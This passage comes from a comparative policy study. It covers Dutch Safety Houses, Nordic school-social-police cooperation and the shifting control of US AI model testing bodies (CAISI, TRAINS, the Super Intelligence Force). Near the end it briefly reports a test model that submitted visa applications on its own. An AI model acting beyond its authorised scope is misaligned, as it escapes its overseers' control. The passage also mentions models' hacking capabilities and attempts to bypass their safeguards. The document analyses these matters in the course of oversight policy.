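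I think this makes a staff shortage the better explanation for most of the gap, at least at the State Department, where the vacancy figure supports what officials said. The later counts are less conclusive than they look. Once the command had dropped its target and narrowed its mission, it may have been content with about 30 people. The objections had also partly succeeded by then, because the Pentagon had given up some of the work it had wanted the civilians for.

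A shortage of resources also makes it harder for a civilian agency to lead. Some federal officials suggested that the planning conferences would go better if the State Department took a lead role, but its limited resources made this unlikely. The Pentagon could therefore remain in charge of the conferences without pushing State aside.

But a shortage is partly a matter of priorities. GAO notes that each agency weighed the Pentagon's request against its other needs, so State in effect decided that it needed the 13 officers more elsewhere. In Vietnam, civilian agencies had opposed the joint organisation but still had 830 advisers in it, because the president had insisted on it in the middle of a war. Nobody applied comparable pressure for AFRICOM. A list of the other new posts that State filled in 2008 and 2009 would help to show whether its objections also mattered. If State was sending mid-level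 officers to those posts while turning down the ones in Stuttgart, the shortage was real, but its objections may have helped to determine which posts went unfilled.

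## Dutch Safety Houses and Nordic cooperation between schools, social services and police

Staff shortages limited how many civilians American departments could send to Africa Command. Dutch municipalities and Nordic social services are in a stronger position, because the local bodies they share with police and prosecutors deal with people they already serve. In some places they lead these bodies, most clearly in the case of the Dutch Safety House (*Veiligheidshuis*), which public prosecutors founded and municipalities took over in 2013.

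### What happens to a case in a Safety House

A Safety House is both a network of organisations and the building where their staff meet. *Resultaten van veiligheidshuizen* (Rovers, 2011), a review for the justice ministry's research centre, WODC, describes how the houses work. The justice members are the prosecution service, the police, the child protection board and the probation service. The other members are one or more municipalities and care organisations such as addiction clinics, mental health services and youth care.

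A Safety House sets up a separate case meeting for each type of problem, and only organisations with a role in that problem attend. Suppose a man is about to leave prison after a series of burglaries. He is addicted to heroin and has nowhere to live. The members of the aftercare meeting select his case and tell one another what they know and what they plan to do. The probation officer explains the conditions of his release, the clinic has a treatment place in three weeks, and the municipality, which coordinates aftercare, can find him a room in two. They then adjust their plans to fit together. The clinic might bring his admission forward to the day he leaves prison, so that he doesn't spend those weeks on the street near his old dealer.

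Rovers found that Safety Houses generally worked worse if their meetings didn't end in concrete decisions about individual people. Every relevant organisation can attend and still only exchange news.

### How the prosecutors lost the lead

The houses grew out of neighbourhood justice offices, which opened in four cities in 1997. A prosecutor worked in each office with a legal secretary and an administrator. When the justice ministry paid for more offices in 1999, the offices' official aims included "steering" the relevant partners, so the prosecutors had an explicit mandate to lead.

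The first Safety House opened in Tilburg in 2002. According to *Landelijke agenda zorg en veiligheid* (2025), a national policy agenda, the prosecution service started it so that criminal law would contribute more to solving complex safety problems. The justice ministry adopted the model and funded houses from 2005. They covered the whole country by the end of 2009.

On 1 January 2013, municipalities took over the lead and became responsible for coordinating the regional partnerships under the 2013 national framework, *Landelijk Kader*. The state grant went to them instead of to the prosecution service. In the north, for example, the city of Groningen received the grant on behalf of its region. Gemeente Groningen told its councillors that the change came from a justice ministry programme to strengthen municipal control of the Safety Houses.

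This is the reverse of the second part of the hypothesis. Central government also made this decision, as it did when Canada returned its drug strategy to Health. Resource dependence theory is hard to test here because the grant and the lead moved on the same day. Wilson's argument about mission may explain why the ministry responsible for prosecutors gave up a lead it had paid for, since finding a room for a former prisoner is very different from a prosecutor's main work. But the only reason the ministry gave was that it wanted municipalities to have more control.

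Care organisations joined while prosecutors still led, so leadership by an enforcement agency did not keep them out. The neighbourhood offices were already working with more partners outside the justice system by 2002, and Rovers counted care organisations among the usual members in 2011. The name changed last, and VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, reports in its *Meerjarenagenda Zorg- en Veiligheidshuizen 2021-2024* that almost all the houses had become Care and Safety Houses in recent years. Prosecutors stayed after losing the lead, and the 2025 agenda still describes the houses as partnerships of criminal justice, care and municipal organisations.

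A municipality pays for care, but it can also use administrative law against people who cause trouble, for example by closing a house where someone sells drugs. Gemeente Groningen lists administrative law alongside care, social assistance and criminal law as the tools its Safety House combines. Under the definitions used here, the lead moved from a coercive agency to a general local government with both welfare and coercive powers. How to classify this change depends on which municipal office runs the Safety House. If the office responsible for public order runs it, the change was smaller than the new name suggests.

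### Whether care or prosecution dominates

Rovers started from 59 studies and kept the 18 that were relevant and met minimum standards. He rated the evidence on eight kinds of result and found positive signs for six, including less reoffending and better living conditions for the people whose cases the houses handled. Only better coordination between the members' interventions received the highest rating. That rating relied on broad agreement among the professionals who took part, and they had some reason to view their own work favourably. Few studies had control groups, so Rovers could not say how much of the improvement the houses had caused.

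His list of the seven most common problems includes the absence of relevant partners, so attendance was a real difficulty, though some of the missing partners may never have joined. The list also includes poor coordination with the members' home organisations and a shortage of aftercare services. Changing the lead cannot fix that shortage by itself, because the man leaving prison will still have to wait if the region has no free treatment places.

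The priorities in 2011 came largely from criminal justice. Nearly every house had meetings on perpetrators of domestic violence, young offenders and repeat offenders, groups that the members defined by their offences rather than their needs. Most of the research on social benefits concerned repeat offenders, and it focused more on reoffending than on whether their lives improved. Prosecution therefore dominated the choice of cases in the early years, although municipalities had some influence because a house could get the ministry's subsidy only if its activities fitted the local safety policy. Much of what the members did in each case was still care.

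WODC returned to the subject in 2016, after the transfer, when Rovers, Hoogeveen and Eijgenraam studied how the 33 remaining houses applied the national framework in *Landelijk kader voor de veiligheidshuizen*. There had been 45 houses in 2010, and the drop is probably largely due to local houses merging into regional ones, a trend Rovers had already noticed. The researchers did not set out to test the framework itself, so their study was not designed to show whether houses did better under municipalities than under prosecutors.

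Rovers lists problems with sharing case information first, and the law addressed them only much later. *Landelijk Kader voor de Nederlandse Zorg- en Veiligheidshuizen* (2024), which replaced the 2013 framework, names an Act on data processing by partnerships as the legal basis for coordinating complex cases from 2025. The Act can't explain why care organisations joined or why municipalities took the lead, because both happened at least twelve years earlier.

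Rules may also matter less day to day than the people applying them. *Onderzoek naar de effecten van een samenwerking* (2016), a study of the Safety House in the north of North Holland province, found that brokering between partners and departing from the usual routes contributed most to success. Members valued partners who did not hold too tightly to rules and procedures. Bardach would recognise this as the work of a skilled coordinator. It is less reassuring for the client, because departing from procedure might mean that a housing officer skips a waiting list, or that a nurse tells a police officer something she heard in confidence.

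### Four Nordic countries, two kinds of lead

The Nordic countries have had similar bodies for longer. Denmark's is SSP, a cooperation between schools, social services and police. *SSP-samarbejdet i det kriminalitetsforebyggende arbejde*, from the Danish social research centre VIVE, describes SSP as a fixed and central part of work with vulnerable children and dates it to 1975, though other accounts give 1977. Norway's version, SLT, coordinates local work against drugs and crime. Some Swedish towns have SSP(f), and Finland has "Anchor" teams in which a police officer, a social worker and a psychiatric nurse share an office.

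*Mixing Logics* (Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros, 2019) compares the policies and laws behind the four models, focusing mainly on violent extremism. These countries had added extremism to the work of existing crime prevention bodies or, in Finland's case, a newer one. The table shows the position in 2019.

| Country | Lead | How an area gets a body | Sharing personal information to prevent crime |
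|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Police | The police chief must set up a district council with the mayors | A broad legal permission covers SSP |
| Finland | Police | Every police department must follow the Anchor model | Mainly with consent, in case of danger, or if another agency needs it for its task |
| Norway | Municipality, with police | Municipality and police agree to cooperate | Only with consent or in exceptional circumstances |
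| Sweden | Social services | Municipality and police agree to cooperate | Possible for people under 21, within narrow limits |

In Denmark and Finland, the police must set up the bodies and also lead them. In Norway and Sweden, the municipality must agree before a body is set up, and it or its social services lead. Four countries are too few to prove a rule, but this suggests that a duty to take part can affect who leads as well as who attends, depending on which agency must bring the others together. England's crime partnerships, where councils and police shared the duty, fit this pattern only loosely.

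Voluntary arrangements can leave gaps. Only about half of Norway's municipalities had SLT, although these were the larger ones, with 76 per cent of the population. In Sweden it was unclear how many municipalities used SSP(f) for extremism. But voluntary bodies can also spread widely. Norway's police councils, where local leaders meet the police, are voluntary too, and 99 per cent of municipalities had one.

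Danish cooperation is more police-led at the top than at the bottom. A 2007 police reform created district councils, where the police director meets the mayors, and local councils in each municipality. According to VIVE, the local councils consist of politicians and officials from schools, social services and the police. Below them, teachers, youth workers and local officers work directly with children. In *Undersøgelse af SSP Køge*, consultants from LG Insight recommended that the town of Køge consider merging its two governing groups. They insisted that the municipality and the police should have equal roles in the new group, evidently because they did not take equality for granted.

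Schools and social services are still partners in SSP after more than forty years, which counts against the idea that police leadership drives welfare agencies out. This is only moderate evidence, because formal membership doesn't show who attends meetings. Decisions about individual teenagers may also have moved to another body while the SSP groups kept meeting as before. Justitsministeriet's *Ny og fælles ramme for SSP-samarbejdet* (2020), a framework from the Danish justice ministry, describes how SSP works with a separate Youth Crime Board in cases aimed at preventing further offending. A researcher could check whether that board now makes those decisions.

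### Where confidentiality kept social services apart

Sweden had the strictest attitude to sharing information in 2019. A police officer who learns that a 16-year-old boy has started going to neo-Nazi meetings must tell social services if she thinks he is at risk. A social worker who hears the same thing from the boy generally can't tell the police if the purpose is only prevention. The information therefore collects with social services, whereas in the British Prevent programme it collects with counter-terrorism police.

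One exception to the Swedish rule lets social services give the police information about someone under 21 if special circumstances create a risk that he will commit crimes, the information could help prevent them, and sharing it would not be inappropriate given the help he is receiving. Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros were surprised by how similar this is to the Danish provision that SSP relies on. Danish authorities treat that provision as a general basis for cooperation. A Swedish official inquiry concluded in 2018 that the exception did not suit early cases of radicalisation, because the link between extreme opinions and later crime was too uncertain. The exception might apply, however, to a young person about to travel abroad to join a terrorist group.

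Two countries with similar rules used them very differently, so the written law can't be the whole safeguard. Swedish social services seem to owe part of their independence to officials who read the exception narrowly. But Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros cite earlier research that found some information sharing in Sweden despite doubtful legal support, so practice was looser than this reading suggests. In Norway, policies recommended sharing information although no general provision allowed it for crime prevention.

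Finland was the only one of the four countries with a separate Act on the rights of social services clients, yet its police were the most firmly in charge. This is evidence against the view that confidentiality keeps welfare agencies in the lead. Strict rules can protect what a client tells a social worker even if they don't affect who chairs the steering group.

### Where the police still took the lead

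Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros distinguish two sets of assumptions that professionals bring to joint work. Under a "societal security logic", professionals aim for public safety, focus on rule-breaking, and follow decisions passed down a chain of command. Under a "social care logic", they aim for the client's well-being, focus on signs of distress, and have more freedom to decide for themselves. Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros tentatively conclude that the security logic had come to dominate policy on extremism, most clearly in Denmark and Finland and least in Sweden.

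Even Sweden was shifting the lead towards criminal justice at the national level. The Ministry of Culture, which is not a welfare agency in the sense used here, had been responsible for work against violent extremism because the government saw this work as a matter of protecting democracy. The responsibility then moved to the Ministry of Justice, and a new national centre opened within the crime prevention council. Social services kept the lead in local groups during this time, so a researcher who looked at only one level of government would have misjudged the direction of change.

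Their conclusion warrants caution because they studied policy documents, and they acknowledge that practice often differs. The practice guides they found also came mainly from the police, so a police view of the work was bound to be prominent. Social services' internal manuals might have given a different impression.

Evidence from Norway is also ambiguous. A 2014 evaluation for the justice ministry found that members from agencies other than the police were unsure about the agenda and formal rules of cooperation between police councils and SLT. Sivenbring and Andersson Malmros take this as a sign that the police were more prominent and the others felt they had to follow, but it could also mean that nobody had written a proper agenda.

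### What these cases have that others lack

Municipal funding distinguishes the Nordic arrangements from the American task force on extremism. Sweden's 290 municipalities are legally and financially responsible for social services and schools, so they can assign a social worker to a case without asking another agency for a grant. Danish municipalities also run schools and social services. But English councils run social care too, and the police still took back the cases that councils had managed in the British pilot. Having its own budget probably helps a welfare agency stay in a multi-agency body, but doesn't give it the lead.

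The Dutch transfer also gave municipalities control over the body's own grant. This is stronger than holding the chair alone, because a municipality that pays the coordinator can decide what the coordinator works on. The arrangement still depends on central government, which provides the grant and could redirect it. But it has lasted far longer than the British pilot, perhaps because it covers the whole country and reversing it would affect every municipality at once.

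None of these cases is a good test of an independent chair. Norway's SLT coordinators, of whom there were 190 in October 2019, come closest. According to a 2008 evaluation by the Norwegian police college, they most often worked in the mayor's staff and preferred to be there because they could see the whole municipality. This resembles the independent manager that Kerr wanted for her police-led team in New Zealand. The same evaluation found that most of the coordinators' work was administrative, and in many municipalities the steering committee above them was the police council. They could organise the work, but this fell short of setting its aims.

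### Did welfare agencies stay by taking on enforcement aims?

Even so, the welfare members may have stayed only because they had started to work like the police, and some of the evidence supports this. Nordic policies ask teachers to look for signs of radicalisation in their classrooms, and some expect social workers to report people at risk while also helping others to leave extremist groups. A young man who wants to leave such a group may stop talking to his social worker once he learns that she is also expected to report people.

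Police have also borrowed methods from social work. Norwegian police have "radicalisation contacts" who hold conversations with young people they are worried about, which is closer to social work than to investigation. In Denmark's Info houses, police and municipal staff assess worrying cases and pass those without a security problem to municipal services for help such as therapy, housing or careers advice. VORTEX's *Multi-agency approaches in prevention* notes that the boundary between security work and other approaches is often blurred in practice. However, an officer who uses these gentler methods may still be trying to find out whether a young person is dangerous.

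Surveys test the objection more directly. If welfare staff had stayed by adopting the police view, teachers and social workers should describe the problem much as officers do. The University of Oslo's *Same but different* reports surveys of all three professions in the four countries, in which police officers were closer to the security view and teachers and social workers closer to the care view. The objection is too strong as it stands, although the professions' views overlapped considerably, especially among people who had worked jointly themselves.

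That overlap might mean that social workers had learned to think like police, that police had learned from social workers, or that people who disliked the other side's outlook had avoided joint work or left it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later, and keep track of those who left.

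National setting matters as well as profession. Christensen, Lindekilde and colleagues (2024) studied how Nordic professionals discuss reported concerns and decide whether someone is a risk, and found that assessments differ between countries. They attribute this partly to how each country organises the work, so a social worker might assess the same boy differently in Gothenburg than in a police-led team in Helsinki.

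Another problem with the objection is its assumption that the welfare members once had purely caring aims in these bodies. Denmark set up SSP to prevent crime among children and young people, and the Dutch houses began with prosecutors who wanted criminal law to do more. Schools and clinics knew this when they joined. They may have accepted the aim of preventing crime because it brought help to clients who would otherwise have got none. Their position differs from that of an agency that joined to provide care and found itself doing surveillance.

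Cases in which someone has stopped offending but still needs care would show which of the two aims prevails. Suppose the man who left prison has committed no burglaries for a year but has lost his room and started using heroin again. If the members of the Safety House close his file because he is no longer offending, they are putting enforcement first, even with a municipality in charge and a clinic at every meeting. If they keep working on his case, they are treating care as an aim in its own right, as the new name suggests.

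## United States bodies for testing and coordinating AI

The Dutch government moved the Safety Houses from prosecutors to municipalities in one step, with a start date and a grant, whereas control over AI model testing in the United States shifted piecemeal. A civilian standards agency chairs the main interagency testing group, which had gained members by May 2026. But in June an executive order gave an important part of the same work to other agencies, and in October the Director of National Intelligence took charge of a new task force to coordinate AI policy.

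These bodies include hardly any social-service agencies, so the member that might lose influence is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian technical agency in the Commerce Department.

### An institute with three names

NIST develops measurements and technical standards. It gained an AI Safety Institute under President Biden to test the most advanced models. According to NIST's updated announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

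On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), uses the new term and lists 30 September as its modification date. This change led to CAISI being renamed again, and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

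The first renaming removed the word "safety", which many people took as a signal about priorities. But neither renaming moved the centre to another department, so neither changed the lead department.

The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. A developer gives the centre's staff access to a model before release, and they might have it try to break into a series of computer systems, record how many it breaks into, and report the results to the developer. Until June 2026 the centre also published some of its assessments. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington, but points out that no agency or company is legally obliged to listen to them. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law either.

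Its budget is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives its annual allocation as $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts this year's funds at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. France similarly left MIVILUDES without a president for nearly two years before moving the mission to the Interior Ministry.

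### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a coordination body called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it chaired from the start. Its members run joint tests, develop new ways to measure what models can do, and contribute equipment and their staff's knowledge.

| Founding member | Type of agency |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute at NIST (chair) | Civilian technical |
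| Defense Department's digital and AI office | Military, so coercive, though its own work is technical |
| National Security Agency (NSA), also in Defense | Intelligence, so coercive |
| Energy Department and ten national laboratories | Mostly technical, with nuclear weapons work |
| Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Mixed |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Civilian technical |

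One agency couldn't do this work alone. If the members want to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, scientists at NIH can tell which steps in the model's answer are correct and which would fail in a laboratory. The Energy Department's laboratories would be better able to judge a model's explanation of how to enrich uranium.

NIH was the only health body among the founders of TRAINS. It mainly funds and carries out medical research, so it counts here as a technical agency, not a welfare agency. TRAINS therefore began with no welfare agency that could leave.

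NIST said in May 2026 that TRAINS had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies. How much it had grown depends on how participants are counted. The summary in the founding announcement lists six bodies: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and NIH. By that count, at least five agencies had joined in eighteen months. But if each national laboratory counts separately, the task force had more than ten participants from the start.

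The update doesn't name the new members or indicate whether NIH still sends anyone. The missing names are a serious gap, because five more intelligence and military offices would have made TRAINS a very different body than five food safety or education agencies would have. A current membership list, with each representative's rank, would answer both questions.

TRAINS dealt with national security from the beginning. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called safe AI a "national security imperative" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's original release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. She also presented the institute as the place to bring the government's expertise together. Officials were describing AI as a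 security matter a year and a half before they gave security agencies the main decisions. Securitisation theory would predict that this language comes before the transfer, but the long interval suggests that the language alone wasn't enough to cause it.

### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST reported the growth of TRAINS. Section 3 gives three departments 60 days to carry out two tasks. The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA.

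Their first task is to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well models can attack computer systems, and to determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The second is to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to show such models to the government early. For both tasks, the three departments must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.

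NIST can therefore comment on the design of the tests, but it has no stated part in the decision that follows. The order gives that decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.

| Task in the order | Who does it | Place of NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Not named |
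| Design the classified tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Design the voluntary arrangement with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Decide on "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | Not named |

The order doesn't mention CAISI or TRAINS. It does let the three departments coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they could ask CAISI to run some of the tests. A general clause preserves any authority that an agency has by law, but it gives CAISI little protection because CAISI's responsibilities have no basis in statute.

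The wording doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold once, after which officials can compare each model with it, or also decides whether each new model has crossed it. The sentence about the director begins "Such a determination" and follows a sentence about the threshold. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, attributes the threshold to all three agencies and doesn't discuss the director's role. The NSA would have much more continuing influence if the director also judged each model, but it makes the final decision on which models the scheme covers under either reading.

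For example, a company that has nearly finished a model unusually good at finding software flaws might ask the government whether the model qualifies. Officials would then run the classified tests. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government then choose some of those partners together, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, so that those organizations can repair their systems before attackers have a similar tool.

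The company can decline at each of these steps. The order expressly creates no licence or permit, so the director of the NSA can designate a model but can't use section 3 to stop its release. McDermott warns that such a voluntary scheme may become the standard of care companies must meet in practice, and that designation could affect how they compete.

Only one of the three lead agencies, the NSA, is clearly coercive. The Treasury collects revenue and enforces sanctions, so it fits none of the classes used here, and CISA mostly helps other organisations defend their networks. The NSA is classed as coercive because of its secret surveillance, and someone who rejects that label would see one group of technical experts replacing another.

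The government soon began to carry out the order. By mid-July it was launching a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws that AI systems had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group closely resembles the clearinghouse described in the order. The tests are harder for outsiders to follow because they are classified.

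### The centre stops publishing

About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and some were angry with him because they thought the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

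Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together. In the part the newspaper quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

There is stronger evidence that the centre stopped publishing than there is for why it stopped. The Associated Press later reported the halt as fact, and members of Congress began asking about the reason in August. Only the unnamed sources have said that Cairncross gave the instruction and what he wanted from it. The stated reason has also become less convincing, because the order's 60 days ended on 1 August and the centre was still not publishing in November.

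In a similar but smaller episode in May, the centre's announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company disappeared from the government's website. The Journal's sources said that White House officials had told the centre to remove it until the order was ready. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department took it down without explanation. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have acted on an instruction from the White House.

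Transformer's two sources said in July that the centre was still testing models and doing research. It no longer spoke publicly, but its main activity continued, so a count of its tests alone might have shown no change.

The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former officials, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but replied with a general statement that Trump had established his new task force, commissioned a report on risks, and would ensure that the United States continued to lead.

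If the two former officials are right, the centre now answers in part to the president's staff, although it formally remains in the Commerce Department. The White House isn't a coercive agency, so this would not be the kind of takeover the hypothesis predicts. The change would be almost the reverse of what happened to MIVILUDES, which moved away from the prime minister's office. An informal arrangement is also much harder to check than the French decree, because it may leave no document.

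### Who decided about Mythos

The government's response to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, gives a better idea of who had influence in practice. The Commerce Department took both models offline by imposing export controls on them. The centre seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

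The article attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. An economic adviser argued for terms more favorable to the industry.

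Hardly any of these people worked for an intelligence service, the police or the armed forces. Cairncross, who took part in the early discussions, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The centre lost influence mostly to senior politicians and their advisers, who might well have overruled the NSA too if they had disliked its advice. This fits the explanation based on a government's own choices better than one based on the resources of coercive agencies.

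### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

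Most of what outsiders know about the Super Intelligence Force's charter comes from copies that newspapers obtained. Three people confirmed to Politico that its copy was authentic, according to the Croatian outlet N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The members include officials from the NSA and Health and Human Services. Hindustan Times also names Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Bessent to the members.

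None of these accounts mentions NIST or its testing centre, but they name only some of the members, so NIST may still have a seat. Health and Human Services' membership is more relevant to the hypothesis because the department pays for care and income support for millions of people, making it the closest thing to a welfare agency in any of the American AI bodies. It may have a seat because of its biologists, though, since the charter gives special attention to biological risks.

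The group first met on 15 October and formally adopted the charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It has 120 days, which takes it to 12 February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* sets out how its leaders divided the work:

| Work | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents, and the response to them | Michael, Pentagon |
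| Critical infrastructure | Kupor, personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson, FTC |
| Carrying out the companies' voluntary accord | Clayton, with Cairncross |
| Study of risks | Sacks |
| Effects on workers and the economy | To go to the Labor Department |

Leading AI companies signed the accord in the fourth row, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, in September. Michael's job includes developing ways for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

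The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for the study of risks, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, chair the council, and that its members seem to focus more narrowly on technology development than earlier members did. The White House chose the council for the study over an existing government centre whose staff test models for some of these risks, though the council could still ask them for help.

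The group counts as intelligence-led under the rule used here, because its chair, Clayton, heads the intelligence services. But he may well run it more like a financial regulator than an intelligence chief. He became Director of National Intelligence only in August, after serving as a federal prosecutor and, in Trump's first term, as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he compares the future oversight of AI to the risk models that banks developed with their regulators. It would help to know who employs the staff who draft the group's papers, because intelligence officers could shape the agenda even if Clayton doesn't think like one.

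The other leaders aren't all security agencies either. They include a regulator and a personnel office, neither of which counts as coercive, and Michael's office, which develops technology although it is part of the military. Clayton defended the group by citing its "diverse skill sets".

Its early actions were mild. Before the first meeting, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and the leaders did not say what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

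The Justice Department has since created its own task force. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the department announced it two days after the November midterm elections. The task force is meant to protect American AI from theft and from misuse by foreign actors and fraudsters, and two senior Justice officials lead it. Investigating fraud is ordinary work for prosecutors, so this isn't evidence of a takeover by enforcement agencies. But AI cases can now go to one more enforcement body without passing through the civilian centre.

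### Members gained, decisions lost

TRAINS gained members while decisions about the most dangerous models moved elsewhere. The replacement is only partial, because the order covers only a model's ability to attack computers. The centre and TRAINS can still test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons. They can also still test cyber capabilities, but other officials will decide what those results mean.

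The Super Intelligence Force, a much more senior group than the centre, took over a different role, that of coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Transformer writes that this had "theoretically" been among the centre's responsibilities, so the centre may never have performed it fully.

The order of events counts against the first part of the hypothesis. No member is known to have left TRAINS before Trump signed the June order, and the chair had been recruiting successfully. The chain of departures in the worked model did not happen here, and having a full panel did not protect the civilian chair.

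Unequal resources can explain why the NSA was a strong candidate, but the NSA had the same advantages when TRAINS began under a civilian chair. A change in government policy explains the timing better, although no election came between the two events. The same administration that renamed the centre in 2025 and let its task force grow decided in 2026 to rely on others. According to the Journal's sources, the order was a victory for Cairncross and Bessent, who had argued for more attention to security. Both men already held senior posts, so looking only for elections and reshuffles would have missed the change.

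New AI models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, which made it harder for the administration to maintain its earlier preference for not intervening. Without these models, Cairncross would probably have found it much harder to persuade the president.

### Should security agencies lead?

The case for involving the NSA starts with what AI models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes systems that find unknown flaws in software, write code to exploit them, and carry out complex operations with very little human help. The NSA is well placed to judge such claims because it attacks and defends computer networks.

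Some of the necessary knowledge is also secret. If a model finds ten flaws in hospital software, the NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting two of them. A civilian tester without that information could misjudge which flaws are most urgent. Keeping tests secret also prevents developers from training models to pass them and attackers from using the results to choose which model to steal.

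These are good reasons to include the NSA, but it was a founding member of TRAINS and could contribute its knowledge there while a civilian agency kept the chair. Supporters of moving the decision need a further claim, such as that an intelligence service will not share its most sensitive information with a group it doesn't control, or that a committee chaired by a small centre is too slow. Either might be true. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, argues that new security risks require coordinated action, which TRAINS already offered.

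A more practical argument for moving the work closer to those in power is that a technically excellent report achieves little if nobody has to read it, as the Mythos decision showed. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had been asking for a greater role in evaluating models. Presidents tend to take these agencies' warnings seriously.

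The most obvious loss is CAISI's published results. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. A hospital buying an AI system could have used CAISI's assessments in a similar way, and outside researchers could have checked them for mistakes. Analysts told the Journal that this openness was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The need to protect classified information doesn't fully explain why the centre stopped publishing altogether, since it could in principle keep its cyber tests secret and still publish its findings on other risks.

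The other main drawback is a narrower view of harm. Suppose a model is mediocre at hacking but gives excellent advice on making a virus more contagious. Under the order it would not become a covered frontier model, because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. TRAINS would have treated it as an urgent case. The Super Intelligence Force does cover biological threats, along with the water supply and civil liberties, but only the cyber tests lead to a formal designation.

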